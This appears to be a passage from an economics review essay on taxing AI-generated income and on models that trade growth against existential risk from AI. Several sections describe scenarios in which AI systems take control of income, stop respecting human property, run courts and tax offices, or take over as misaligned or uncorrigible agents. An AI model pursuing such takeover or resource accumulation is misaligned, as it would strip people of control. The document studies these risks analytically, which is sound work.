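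Before full automation, wages can still pay for a good deal of redistribution. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, study an economy in which human engineers build the AI. The engineers' wages rise faster than GDP, while people who compete with AI earn less. Taxing the engineers to compensate those people can leave every worker better off than before AI. If the aim is only to protect displaced workers' old standard of living, the tax rate rises at first and later falls, because the engineers become so rich that a small part of their pay is enough. If everyone is to gain equally, the rate has to keep rising. These taxes depend little on the assumption that AI stays under its owners' control, because the money reaches people as wages before the government taxes it, but they fail under full automation, when AI builds AI.

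Korinek and Lockwood would then tax consumption. A constant consumption tax of 25 percent has the same effect as a 20 percent tax on wages plus a one-time 20 percent levy on existing wealth, because each dollar a person has or earns buys a fifth less. It taxes spending now and later at the same rate, so it doesn't discourage saving, whereas a tax on capital income does because it makes later consumption more expensive. In an AK economy without labour, Korinek and Lockwood find that a high enough consumption tax, paid out in equal transfers, could make everyone's consumption almost equal without slowing growth. In practice, evasion and untaxed activities at home limit how high the rate can go, which makes taxing capital income a useful second choice.

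The consumption tax depends on the simplest form of appropriation, which is people receiving income they can spend. If AI systems use the output to build more computers, there is no consumer sale to tax.

### Which taxes keep their base

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, by Growiec and colleagues, compares many more policies. Its production function has two levels:

Y = (α × K^θ + (1 − α) × S^θ)^(1/θ),

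S = (β × H^ω + (1 − β) × AI^ω)^(1/ω).

This is a simplified version of the hardware–software framework from the first section. K is physical capital, including computers and robots, and S is the thinking that people (H) and AI software (AI) supply to operate it. α and β are weights. As before, the elasticity of substitution between machines and thinking is below one, so θ is below zero. The value of ω depends on how far automation has advanced.

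| Stage | Human and AI thinking | Who ends up with the income |
|---|---|---|
| AI as a tool | Complements (ω below zero) | Workers and owners of physical capital |
| Partial automation | Complements in some essential tasks, substitutes in others | The same, possibly after a long period of high AI income |
| Full automation | Substitutes in all essential tasks (ω above zero) | Owners of physical capital |

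AI software loses its share of income in all three stages. In the first two, software becomes plentiful while human thinking stays scarce. Under full automation, the scarce input is the hardware that software runs on. For example, with equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, a tenfold increase in thinking relative to hardware raises hardware's share of income from 50 to 91 percent. Software's share keeps falling only while software grows faster than hardware. If the two grew at the same rate, its share would stay constant, and a tax on software would keep its base.

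The ranking of policies follows from this result. The table adds the part of the control assumption on which each policy most depends.

| Policy | Lasting effect on inequality under full automation | What it needs from control |
|---|---|---|
| UBC | Lowers inequality of both ownership and income | Appropriation by citizens: companies keep paying dividends on their shares |
| Capital or compute tax, paid out as UBI | Lowers inequality of income | Appropriation by the state, whoever holds the capital |
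| Permits to build computers and robots, paid out as UBI | Lowers inequality of income | Direction of the AI systems that build and inspect the machines |
| Energy or land tax, paid out as UBI | Lowers it, but less reliably | Appropriation by the state within its own territory |
| Consumption tax, paid out as UBI | Lowers it, but less reliably | Appropriation by people, who must receive income to spend it |
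| Tax on AI services (a "token tax"), paid out as UBI | None | Appropriation through sales: somebody buys the AI's work at a recorded price |

All these policies work only if they last and if AI systems are directed to produce goods and services for people, because people can spend a transfer only on what those systems produce for them.

The permits come from a plan by Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation. Governments would confine AI-run industry to special zones, cap the number of computers and robots, and auction the right to build them. The permits would be harder to evade than a tax because companies would have to pay before building anything. Governments could also use the plan to keep machines from those who shouldn't have them, although under full automation AI systems would do much of the inspecting.

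A token tax may still be useful earlier. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026), a note by the same three economists, finds that taxing AI becomes optimal once people in cognitive jobs start to consider manual ones.

Korinek and Lockwood are more critical of compute taxes than this ranking suggests, because such taxes discourage investment when people still consume most output. They recommend taxing AI services when consumers buy them and leaving business use untaxed. The two analyses differ largely because Growiec and colleagues deliberately leave saving and investment decisions out of their framework. Their ranking shows which taxes reach the income that matters, but not how much each tax would reduce growth.

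### Capital that leaves or is never built

Trammell and Patel, who expect ownership to concentrate under full automation, favour a high, progressive tax on capital itself. They accept that a flat consumption tax would be more efficient in an AK economy, but expect that ownership, and political power with it, would keep concentrating under such a tax. They recommend taxing large inheritances especially heavily and topping up small ones, perhaps with a payment to every newborn. People care less about money they leave to heirs than about money they will spend themselves, and about half of bequests are savings people did not live to use. Taxing bequests should therefore discourage saving less than other capital taxes do.

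An inheritance tax applies only when an owner dies, so it would never apply to the AI-run foundation described in the previous section. Trammell and Patel's proposed minimum spending rate would fit that case better. It would extend the kind of rule that already applies to foundations to rich individuals, at a higher rate. They acknowledge that owners might respond by "spending" on something close to investment, such as research.

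Trammell and Patel worry mainly that capital can move. Machines rarely cross borders, but an investor can let them wear out in one country and build new ones in another. Suppose she starts with equal amounts in two countries and one of them raises its tax. At a return of 5 percent, she needs about a decade to have twice as much in the lower-tax country as in the other. In the benchmark economy, she would need about two years. Full automation also removes a reason to stay, since a robot factory needs no local workers. They therefore think a capital tax would have to be global. Land cannot move, but a tax on natural resources could raise at most what they earn, which is only about 5 percent of world income.

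Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that even a global tax would fail, because savers can also avoid it by saving less. If they require a 5 percent return after tax, a 50 percent tax means machines must earn 10 percent before tax. Investors build fewer machines until the remaining ones are scarce enough to earn that much. Workers then have less equipment, and their wages fall. Albrecht adds that Trammell and Patel rely on capital that grows readily when returns are good, and that such capital also shrinks readily when a government taxes it.

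This is a serious objection for the decades in which wages still matter, the period Albrecht cares about most. He considers a labour share of zero a special case that may never arrive. If it does, wages will be too small a part of the economy to bear much of the tax, and in an AK economy having fewer machines does not make each one earn more. The tax slows growth instead. In the benchmark economy, machines earn 35 percent a year after wear, so owners who required 4 percent would keep accumulating them unless the tax took at least about 89 percent of that return.

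Albrecht expects rapid progress to make AI equipment obsolete quickly, and he thinks leading hardware could plausibly lose 30 percent of its value a year. At that rate the benchmark's machines would earn only 10 percent, and accumulation would stop at a tax of 60 percent. That would still leave room for a large transfer, since a fifth of the owners' net income would give people far more than they earned from work if the labour share were 1 percent.

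### Income beyond the state's reach

Everyone in this dispute assumes that the capital belongs to people. Growiec and colleagues relax that assumption in their equation for what a country's residents have to spend:

income = (1 − τ_K)(1 − ζ_K) × rK + (1 − τ_H) × wH + (1 − τ_AI)(1 − ζ_AI) × p × AI + T.

Here rK, wH and p × AI are the incomes of physical capital, human thinking and AI software, each τ is a tax rate, and T is the transfer. Each ζ (zeta) is the share of an income that goes to foreign owners or autonomous AI rather than to residents.

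The equation does not specify where T comes from or whether the government can tax the income that ζ removes, which strongly affects how much revenue a given tax rate raises. Suppose, with illustrative numbers that come from no published model, that AI income from software and hardware together is 80 percent of GDP and the government taxes it at 20 percent. If the government can tax all of it, it raises 16 percent of GDP. If it can tax only half, it raises 8 percent and would have to double the rate to make up the difference. If it can tax only a fifth, it would have to take all of that fifth to raise 16 percent of GDP.

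The effect of a transfer also depends on whom the government taxes. Suppose that AI systems hold the half of AI income that is out of reach. People receive the other half, worth 40 percent of GDP, plus 20 percent from work and other sources, for a total of 60 percent. A tax on their own AI income that moves 8 percent of GDP from some people to others can correct inequality among them, but their total stays at 60 percent. To make up for the income that people fail to appropriate, the government would have to tax the AI-held half as well, which at the same rate would raise people's total to 68 percent.

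Growiec and colleagues describe how that failure might develop. Companies under competitive pressure let AI systems manage the income from AI services, or the systems take control of it, so ζ_AI rises towards one. As long as the AI systems respect human property, a dual economy emerges in which humans and AI systems both accumulate physical capital. The AI-run part grows much faster, and ζ_K also approaches one. If the two economies later compete for land, energy or minerals, AI systems might stop respecting human property altogether, a case the policy comparison excludes.

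Inequality among people may fall in the dual economy even when people become poorer, so it is a poor measure of success. For example, if two people each earn 10 from work, and one receives 90 from capital and the other 10, their incomes are 100 and 20, a ratio of five to one. If AI systems then take half of all capital income, the two incomes fall to 55 and 15, and the ratio falls to about 3.7 to one.

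### Are AI owners like foreign owners?

Growiec and colleagues treat income that goes to autonomous AI the same as income that goes to foreigners when they analyze inequality within a country. This is correct as accounting, since residents have the same amount to spend whoever receives the rest. Taxes on foreign investors may also be a practical starting point for taxing autonomous AI, because governments have long experience of taxing these investors where they earn their money.

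A government's options for recovering the loss depend partly on who controls the capital. Foreign owners usually have a home government that other governments can negotiate with or pressure. Trammell and Patel give the example of a 2010 American law under which foreign banks faced a 30 percent tax on payments from the United States unless they reported their American customers. Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy as a result. An autonomous AI system may have no home government. But its computers need electricity and are located in some country, so in the early years a government might find it easier to collect from an AI-run data centre than from a foreign billionaire. Corporate taxes already apply to non-human legal entities, although Korinek and Lockwood point out that deductions for depreciation and interest exempt much of the ordinary return on capital.

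Governments would also have less bargaining power over AI systems than over foreign investors. A foreign investor who needs a country's workers and customers has reason to accept its taxes, but AI systems that supply their own labour and buy mainly from one another have much less reason to do so. Full automation narrows this difference, however, because foreign owners would no longer need the workers either. Trammell and Patel warn that a country which attracted most of the world's capital could outgrow all the others combined and threaten any that tried to impose sanctions on it.

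The comparison between AI systems and foreign shareholders is weakest on who governs, because foreign shareholders do not normally run the tax office. Under full automation, AI systems would assess the returns, audit the companies and carry out the court orders, and they might be copies of the systems that manage the taxed businesses. Collecting the tax would then depend on people directing the AI systems in government as well as those in the economy. A country that lost half its AI income to foreigners could still have a tax authority that worked for its residents, but it might not if that income went to AI systems.

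### Taxing an AI system that owns everything

In the second stage of their analysis, Korinek and Lockwood consider the extreme case of lost ownership, in which one AI entity owns all capital and people live entirely on the tax it pays. Each year the entity spends part of its resources on its own goals, and the government takes a fraction of what remains, including the capital itself. They compare this to harvesting a growing tree, since taking more now leaves less to grow. If people's satisfaction rises with the logarithm of their consumption, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, or about 4 percent a year.

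Capital that would grow by 20 percent a year without the tax grows by about 15 percent with it. People who care more about smooth consumption should take more now, because they expect to be much richer later. With one standard set of parameter values, the best tax rate is about 11 percent, which lowers growth to about 7 percent.

These rates maximise human consumption over time but may do little to preserve a human share of wealth. In the two-owner example of the previous section, AI-held capital grows by 33 percent a year and human-owned capital by 15 percent. An annual levy of 4 percent on AI-held capital would slow its growth only to about 29 percent. The AI systems reinvest 38 percent of their capital's value each year and lose 5 percent to wear. To match the 15 percent growth of human-owned capital, they would have to reinvest only 20 percent. That would take a tax of about 47 percent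 on their income before wear, if people spent all the revenue.

The AI entity in this model pays whatever the government asks. It never hides assets, moves them abroad or lobbies for a lower rate, and the tax does not change the fraction it spends on its own goals. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, a response to an earlier draft, separates two situations that the model combines. If people are still in charge of the AI, he sees little difficulty, because output is abundant, most countries already tax capital income, and taxing the owners would help people accept the system as legitimate. If people are not in charge, he asks why the AI would "allow" them to tax it, and he doubts that taxation would mean much.

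In Korinek and Lockwood's account, the AI entity may stand for a few very rich people who reinvest nearly everything, or for AI systems that accumulate resources for their own purposes. A working government could tax the rich people like anyone else. In the case of the AI systems, private appropriation has already failed, and the tax can replace it only if the state can still collect taxes. AI systems might agree to pay 4 percent because fighting over it would cost them more. But the rate would then depend on what each side could do to the other, whereas in the model it depends only on human patience.

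Korinek and Lockwood also recommend acquiring ownership early, through public investment funds, universal basic capital (UBC), or promises by AI companies to share exceptional profits. If a public fund buys shares now, the government does not have to introduce a new tax after AI systems have become powerful, and the fund's income rises automatically if AI turns out to be transformative. They suggest that broad ownership may also delay the stage at which AI absorbs most resources. Decades later, however, the fund would still need companies to pay its dividends and courts to enforce its claims, and AI might by then be running both the companies and the courts.

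## When loss of control is a catastrophe with a probability

Diversion, supervision and AI-held capital all change how an automated economy works from day to day. Economists who allow for misalignment more often treat it as a single event. In their models, AI remains perfectly controlled capital until, with some probability, everyone dies or loses power for good. The growth equations stay the same, and the probability matters only when the modeller asks whether the growth is worth the risk.

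This literature is recent. Naudé (2022), in *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, still described existential risk from AI as science fiction, though he wanted economists to study it more. An existential risk threatens human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

### Trading growth against survival

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, reduces the choice to one decision, which is how long to run an advanced AI. After T years, consumption per person has grown from c₀ to c₀ × e^(gT), and the probability that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). Survivors then consume the same amount for ever. Society should keep the AI running as long as

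δ × v(c) ≤ g,

where g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk of extinction, and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and puts yearly consumption per person at $40,000, so v is about 6. A one percent chance of extinction is then as bad as losing 6 percent of consumption. If AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year, people should at first accept a yearly risk of up to 1.7 percent.

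When they should stop depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a parameter γ, called risk aversion. If γ is 1, satisfaction (utility) rises with the logarithm of consumption and has no upper limit. If γ is 2, utility under Jones's figures is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today's. Death has a utility of zero.

| Consumption | Utility if γ = 1 | Utility if γ = 2 |
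|---|---|---|
| Today's level | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Twice as much | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| 10 times as much | 8.3 | 6.9 |
| 55 times as much | 10.0 | 7.0 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 7.0 |

With γ at 2, people already have six sevenths of the greatest satisfaction that consumption could give them, so they have more to lose from extinction than to gain from growth. If the yearly risk is 1 percent, they should run the AI for 4.5 years, which makes them 57 percent richer and carries a 4 percent chance of extinction. With γ at 1 and the same yearly risk, they should run it for 40 years, which makes them 55 times as rich and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, they should never start, with either value of γ. Jones says he made up both risk figures to show how the trade-off works.

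Poorer people have more reason to accept risk in exchange for growth. If γ is 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at 2.5 years of average consumption for her income group, so she would accept a yearly risk of 4 percent for the same growth. Rich and poor people therefore have conflicting interests that a single figure for acceptable risk doesn't show.

### When AI also lengthens lives

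In a richer version of the model, the catastrophe either happens as soon as society adopts AI or never happens. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The table gives the highest one-off risk of extinction that would be worth taking.

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited consumption and half the death rate |
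|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

The row for γ = 2 is easy to check by hand. With future years discounted at an effective rate of 2 percent, total welfare is 325 without AI, about 342 with 10 percent growth and 350 with unlimited consumption. Even unlimited consumption raises welfare by only 8 percent, so it doesn't justify a risk of extinction above 7.1 percent.

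Longer lives change how much existential risk is worth accepting, because they do not lose their value as people get richer. Jones describes them as being in the same units as existential risk. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and a rich person would value those extra 100 years far more than doubling their wealth.

Giving more weight to future generations lowers the acceptable risk if AI only raises consumption. With γ at 2 and unlimited consumption, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. If AI also halves the death rate, it rises to 91 percent. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever, and this welfare measure counts every additional person as a gain. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births, doubling the length of life justifies a risk of up to 50 percent. Readers who do not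 count additional people as a gain have less reason to accept either figure.

The comparison also assumes that people get the longer lives only by taking the gamble. AI tools that people still direct might find some of the same cures, in which case only the remaining cures count as a benefit of the risky system. Jones notes that he leaves out spending on safety and the option of waiting until the risk is lower. An online extension of the model, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, allows for a pause. After a correction to its code in August 2025, its results include cases in which some pause is better than none.

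Jones treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people. Many people would consider extinction worse because nobody would be left to carry on, so they should accept less risk than the table suggests.

### Four probabilities instead of one

A single figure for extinction risk gives no hint of how control fails. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner divide it into four probabilities, each of which applies only if the previous steps have led there:

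- p₁: transformative AI arrives within a given period.
- p₂: AI takes over, meaning that it makes the most important decisions and people can no longer interfere.
- p₃: the AI that takes over is misaligned from the start.
- p₄: the AI is aligned at first but not corrigible, so nobody can correct its goals when circumstances change or people discover a mistake.

The probability of doom, meaning extinction or permanent disempowerment, is

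p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

The table shows all five outcomes, with an example in which each probability is one half.

| Outcome | Probability | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No transformative AI, and growth much as before | 1 − p₁ | 50% |
| Transformative AI without a takeover, and somewhat faster growth | p₁(1 − p₂) | 25% |
| Takeover by misaligned AI, and doom | p₁p₂p₃ | 12.5% |
| Takeover by AI that is aligned but not corrigible, and doom later | p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄ | 6.25% |
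| Takeover by aligned and corrigible AI, and explosive growth that benefits people | p₁p₂(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄) | 6.25% |

None of the five outcomes combines explosive growth with human control, because Growiec and Prettner treat human decision-makers as a bottleneck. In the good outcome, people benefit because the AI pursues what is good for them. They thus replace the assumption that owners control AI with an assumption about the AI's goals, and they still model the good outcome with the equations of a planner who maximises human welfare.

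In the example, p(doom) is 19 percent. Halving p₁ or p₂ cuts p(doom) to 9 percent, while halving p₃ or p₄ cuts it only to 16 percent. Even if AI were certain to be aligned at first (p₃ = 0), the risk would still be 12.5 percent, because the same AI could fail later. Arrival (p₁) and takeover (p₂) therefore matter most in this case. Preventing a takeover sacrifices less than preventing transformative AI, because people keep the somewhat faster growth. In the terms used here, p₂ is the probability that durability fails.

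Different probabilities can change the order. If AI is certain to arrive, p₂ is 0.8, and p₃ and p₄ are both 0.1, p(doom) is 15 percent. Lowering p₃ by ten percentage points then reduces p(doom) by 7.2 points, while lowering p₂ by the same amount reduces it by only 1.9. p(doom) is nearly the same as in the first case, but the chance of explosive growth that benefits people is 65 percent instead of 6 percent.

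Both cases are among the nine scenarios in *The Economics of p(doom)*, whose totals range from 0.01 to 95 percent. Growiec and Prettner match each total to a published estimate by a well-known person, but they chose the four probabilities themselves and know of no survey that has asked experts for them.

### Why estimates of acceptable risk differ so much

Growiec and Prettner then calculate how much risk would be worth taking. In their baseline, risk aversion is 1.5, people discount the future at 3 percent a year, and AI raises annual growth from 1.75 to 30 percent. Under these assumptions, society should build transformative AI only if the chance of immediate doom is below 0.28 percent. If extinction is certain to follow eventually, it has to be at least 196 years away for AI to be worth building. The highest acceptable chance of immediate doom is 45 percent with risk aversion of 1, and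 about 0.001 percent with risk aversion of 2.

That last figure is thousands of times lower than Jones's 4.9 percent for the same risk aversion. Most of the gap comes from an assumption about how good life is today. The published results are consistent with starting consumption of about 47,000 times the level at which life is no better than death. In the baseline, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. With Jones's value of six years, the same equations would give a baseline limit of about 16 percent instead of 0.28 percent.

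The qualitative result holds after this change, since greater risk aversion still makes the gamble less attractive. But 0.28 percent is a poor basis for a safety standard, because it depends on a value of life far above the one Jones takes from people's willingness to pay for small reductions in the risk of death.

Estimates of how much to spend on safety depend less on the assumptions chosen. With risk aversion of 1 and the other baseline values, people would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. With Jones's value of life, they would still give up about 80 percent. *The Economics of p(doom)* contrasts such figures with an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020, and concludes that humanity invests far too little.

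These numbers make more spending look worthwhile, but they measure only what complete safety would be worth. The right budget depends on how much risk each additional dollar removes, which the model does not include. If another billion dollars would not reduce the risk, spending it would not be justified, however much people would be willing to pay for complete safety.

### Adopting AI while learning about its dangers

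Jones's model and Growiec and Prettner's model both treat the danger as known. In Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), society learns about the danger while some industries already use the new technology. If a disaster happens, the technology does harm in every industry that uses it, and some of those industries cannot return to the old technology. In this model, an industry should adopt the new technology when the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being unable to abandon it.

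In their numerical example, the initial probability of disaster is 20 percent. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive, destroys value equal to between one and five times the output of each industry affected, and leaves half of the adopters unable to switch back. If no disaster has happened, the probability that one still lies ahead falls, by their formula, to about 8 percent after 20 years and 3 percent after 40. The least dangerous industries should adopt first, and adoption should speed up as confidence grows.

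In this example, the more the new technology raises growth, the more slowly it should be adopted. Output grows by 2 percent a year with the old technology. If the new technology raises growth to 2.6 percent, full adoption should take about 40 years, and if it raises growth to 3.8 percent, almost 60. This is because a more productive technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and a short delay matters less when most of the benefits lie far in the future. The result reverses if the damage is smaller than the industry's output, because people would then want to keep using the technology even after a disaster.

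Private firms adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt in the wrong order, since the industries most dangerous to society are not always the most dangerous to their owners. A uniform tax can slow adoption but cannot change this order. Policymakers can change it by taxing each industry separately or by barring the most dangerous industries from adopting until people know more.

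This is hard to apply to full automation for two reasons. First, the calculation requires the discount rate, 4 percent in the example, to exceed the new technology's growth rate. An economy that grew by 15 or 30 percent a year forever would break that condition, so the 40- and 60-year figures are of little use in deciding how slowly to approach explosive growth. Second, the case for caution assumes that people learn about the risk from years without a disaster. In the model, they learn at the same rate however widely they use the technology. But if durability fails only at the last step, decades of cautious use would not reveal it. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest studying experiments in a few industries, which would help only if failures there resembled failures in a fully automated economy.

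### Whether faster growth raises total risk

Slowing technological progress is safer only if staying at the current level of technology is safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) point out in *Existential Risk and Growth* that a society with dangerous technology risks catastrophe every year until it finds a way to make that technology safe. Faster progress can raise the risk in a given year and still lower the chance that a catastrophe ever happens.

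"Existential Risk and Growth" gives two reasons why faster technological progress can reduce the risk of catastrophe. Faster progress shortens the time that society spends at each dangerous level of technology. It also makes people richer, and so willing to give up more consumption for safety. If governments act on that willingness, risk first rises with technology and then falls, and faster growth brings the safer period forward. This pattern is called an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar curve that economists have proposed for inequality.

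The argument works best for state risks, such as the yearly chance of nuclear war, which last as long as society stays at a given level of technology. A transition risk comes from inventing or introducing something new and then passes. If society faces a state risk of 0.1 percent a year for a century, plus a 2 percent transition risk when it introduces advanced AI, the total risk is about 11 percent. Doubling the speed of progress shortens the century to 50 years, which lowers the total unless the haste raises the AI risk above about 7 percent.

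AI could fall on either side of that line. Much of the danger in Jones's second model and in Growiec and Prettner's p₃ comes at the moment of adoption or takeover. Moving faster doesn't shorten exposure to that danger, and it may leave less time for testing. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that acceleration can raise total risk when policy fails badly enough or when acceleration itself adds to the danger. In an early draft, Aschenbrenner also found that catastrophe may be unavoidable if risk grows quickly with the size of the economy and research soon yields diminishing returns.

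A contributor to the online discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* doubts that the argument holds if the peak of risk is very high, as it might be with AI. The contributor adds that people could spend a larger share of resources on safety without changing the growth rate, which would flatten the peak and avoid the choice between crossing it quickly or slowly.

In a revised version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate which minimises total risk is typically positive and may well be high. Below that rate, faster growth gives people both more consumption and more safety. This is a good argument against stopping all technological progress, but a much weaker one for speeding up AI in particular, since other technologies can also make a society richer and reduce its existing dangers.

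### What the probability does to advice on speed and investment

RAND estimated that forgoing AI agents would cost between 1.2 and 2.8 years of GDP, but it left out any chance of catastrophe. Jones's value of life provides a way to include that chance. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption, consumption is 70 percent of GDP, and people discount the future at RAND's rate of 8 percent, extinction would destroy the equivalent of about 52 years of GDP. Forgoing agents is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of extinction by at least 2 to 5 percentage points. If the growth gap lasts beyond 2045, that threshold rises to between 5 and 15 points.

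The same method can be used to judge whether a delay is worthwhile. RAND values the arrival of agents one year earlier at about 60 percent of a year's GDP, so a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of extinction by at least 1.1 percentage points. A one-month delay needs to lower it by only about 0.1 percentage points. A delay could easily meet this threshold if it gives researchers time to fix a known fault, but not if it only postpones the same risk.

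The effect on investment depends on where the risk comes from. GATE's planner, who invests a fifth of world output in AI, would treat a constant extinction risk that nobody can change as extra impatience. In the earlier example with a 30 percent return, a yearly risk of 1 percent only lowers the consumption growth rate the planner chooses from 28 to 27 percent.

If the investment itself creates the risk, the advice can reverse. By Jones's rule, a programme that makes people 10 percent richer each year and adds a yearly extinction risk of 1 percent has a net benefit of about 4 percent of consumption at first. If the added risk is 2 percent, the programme has a net loss of about 2 percent, so the best amount to invest is zero. In Pinter's model, a shared loss also becomes more likely as firms install more AI, though it destroys income instead of lives. A growth forecast that only adds a fixed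 probability of catastrophe would leave out this effect of investment on risk.

These calculations treat humanity as one careful decision-maker. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and heads of AI companies to decide, and they suspect these people are unusually willing to take existential risks. Competition may also push them to go ahead. Even if the acceptable risk for society were 5 percent, the people deciding could therefore accept far more.

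### Losing control while output keeps growing

In all these models, people receive everything that AI produces until the catastrophe. If owners lose some of the proceeds, the models overstate the benefits of taking the risk. Suppose that AI makes output grow by 10 percent a year but human consumption grows by only 5 percent. In Jones's second model with γ at 2, the acceptable risk of extinction then falls from 4.9 to 3.2 percent. If human consumption grows no faster than it would have without AI, no risk is worth taking, however large the economy becomes.

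The catastrophe is an equally simple drop in utility to zero. That describes extinction, but permanent disempowerment can take many forms. If people lost power but their consumption stayed at today's level for ever, total welfare in the same model would be 300, compared with 325 without AI. Judged by consumption alone, this outcome is about a thirteenth as bad as extinction, so counting both as "doom" would greatly exaggerate the harm from this form of disempowerment.

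The opposite error occurs when people become rich while losing power. In the two-owner example, human consumption grows by 15 percent a year while the human share of capital falls to 7 percent in 40 years. A planner with Jones's utility function would accept a 5.6 percent chance of extinction to enter that economy. The planner would not count the gradual disempowerment described earlier as a loss until it reduced consumption or shortened lives, because the function assigns no value to deciding what happens next.

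*The Economics of p(doom)* comes closest to including a gradual loss of control. In one version of its model, side effects of growth build up, including people's loss of purpose and influence, so the yearly risk of extinction rises with the logarithm of consumption. If each unit of log consumption adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk, humanity survives for an average of 125 years at 10 percent growth and 72 years at 30 percent. The risk grows gradually, but the loss still comes all at once, because people consume as their planner intends until the day they die out.

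The advice would be different if people could reverse a loss of control. Acemoglu and Lensman let some industries return to the old technology, which makes early adoption less dangerous, but they assume a fixed chance of returning. In an automated economy, that chance would probably fall as people lost skills, records and working alternatives. Spending to keep those alternatives usable could then be worth as much as spending to make a takeover less likely, but a model that contains only full control and extinction can't include this benefit.
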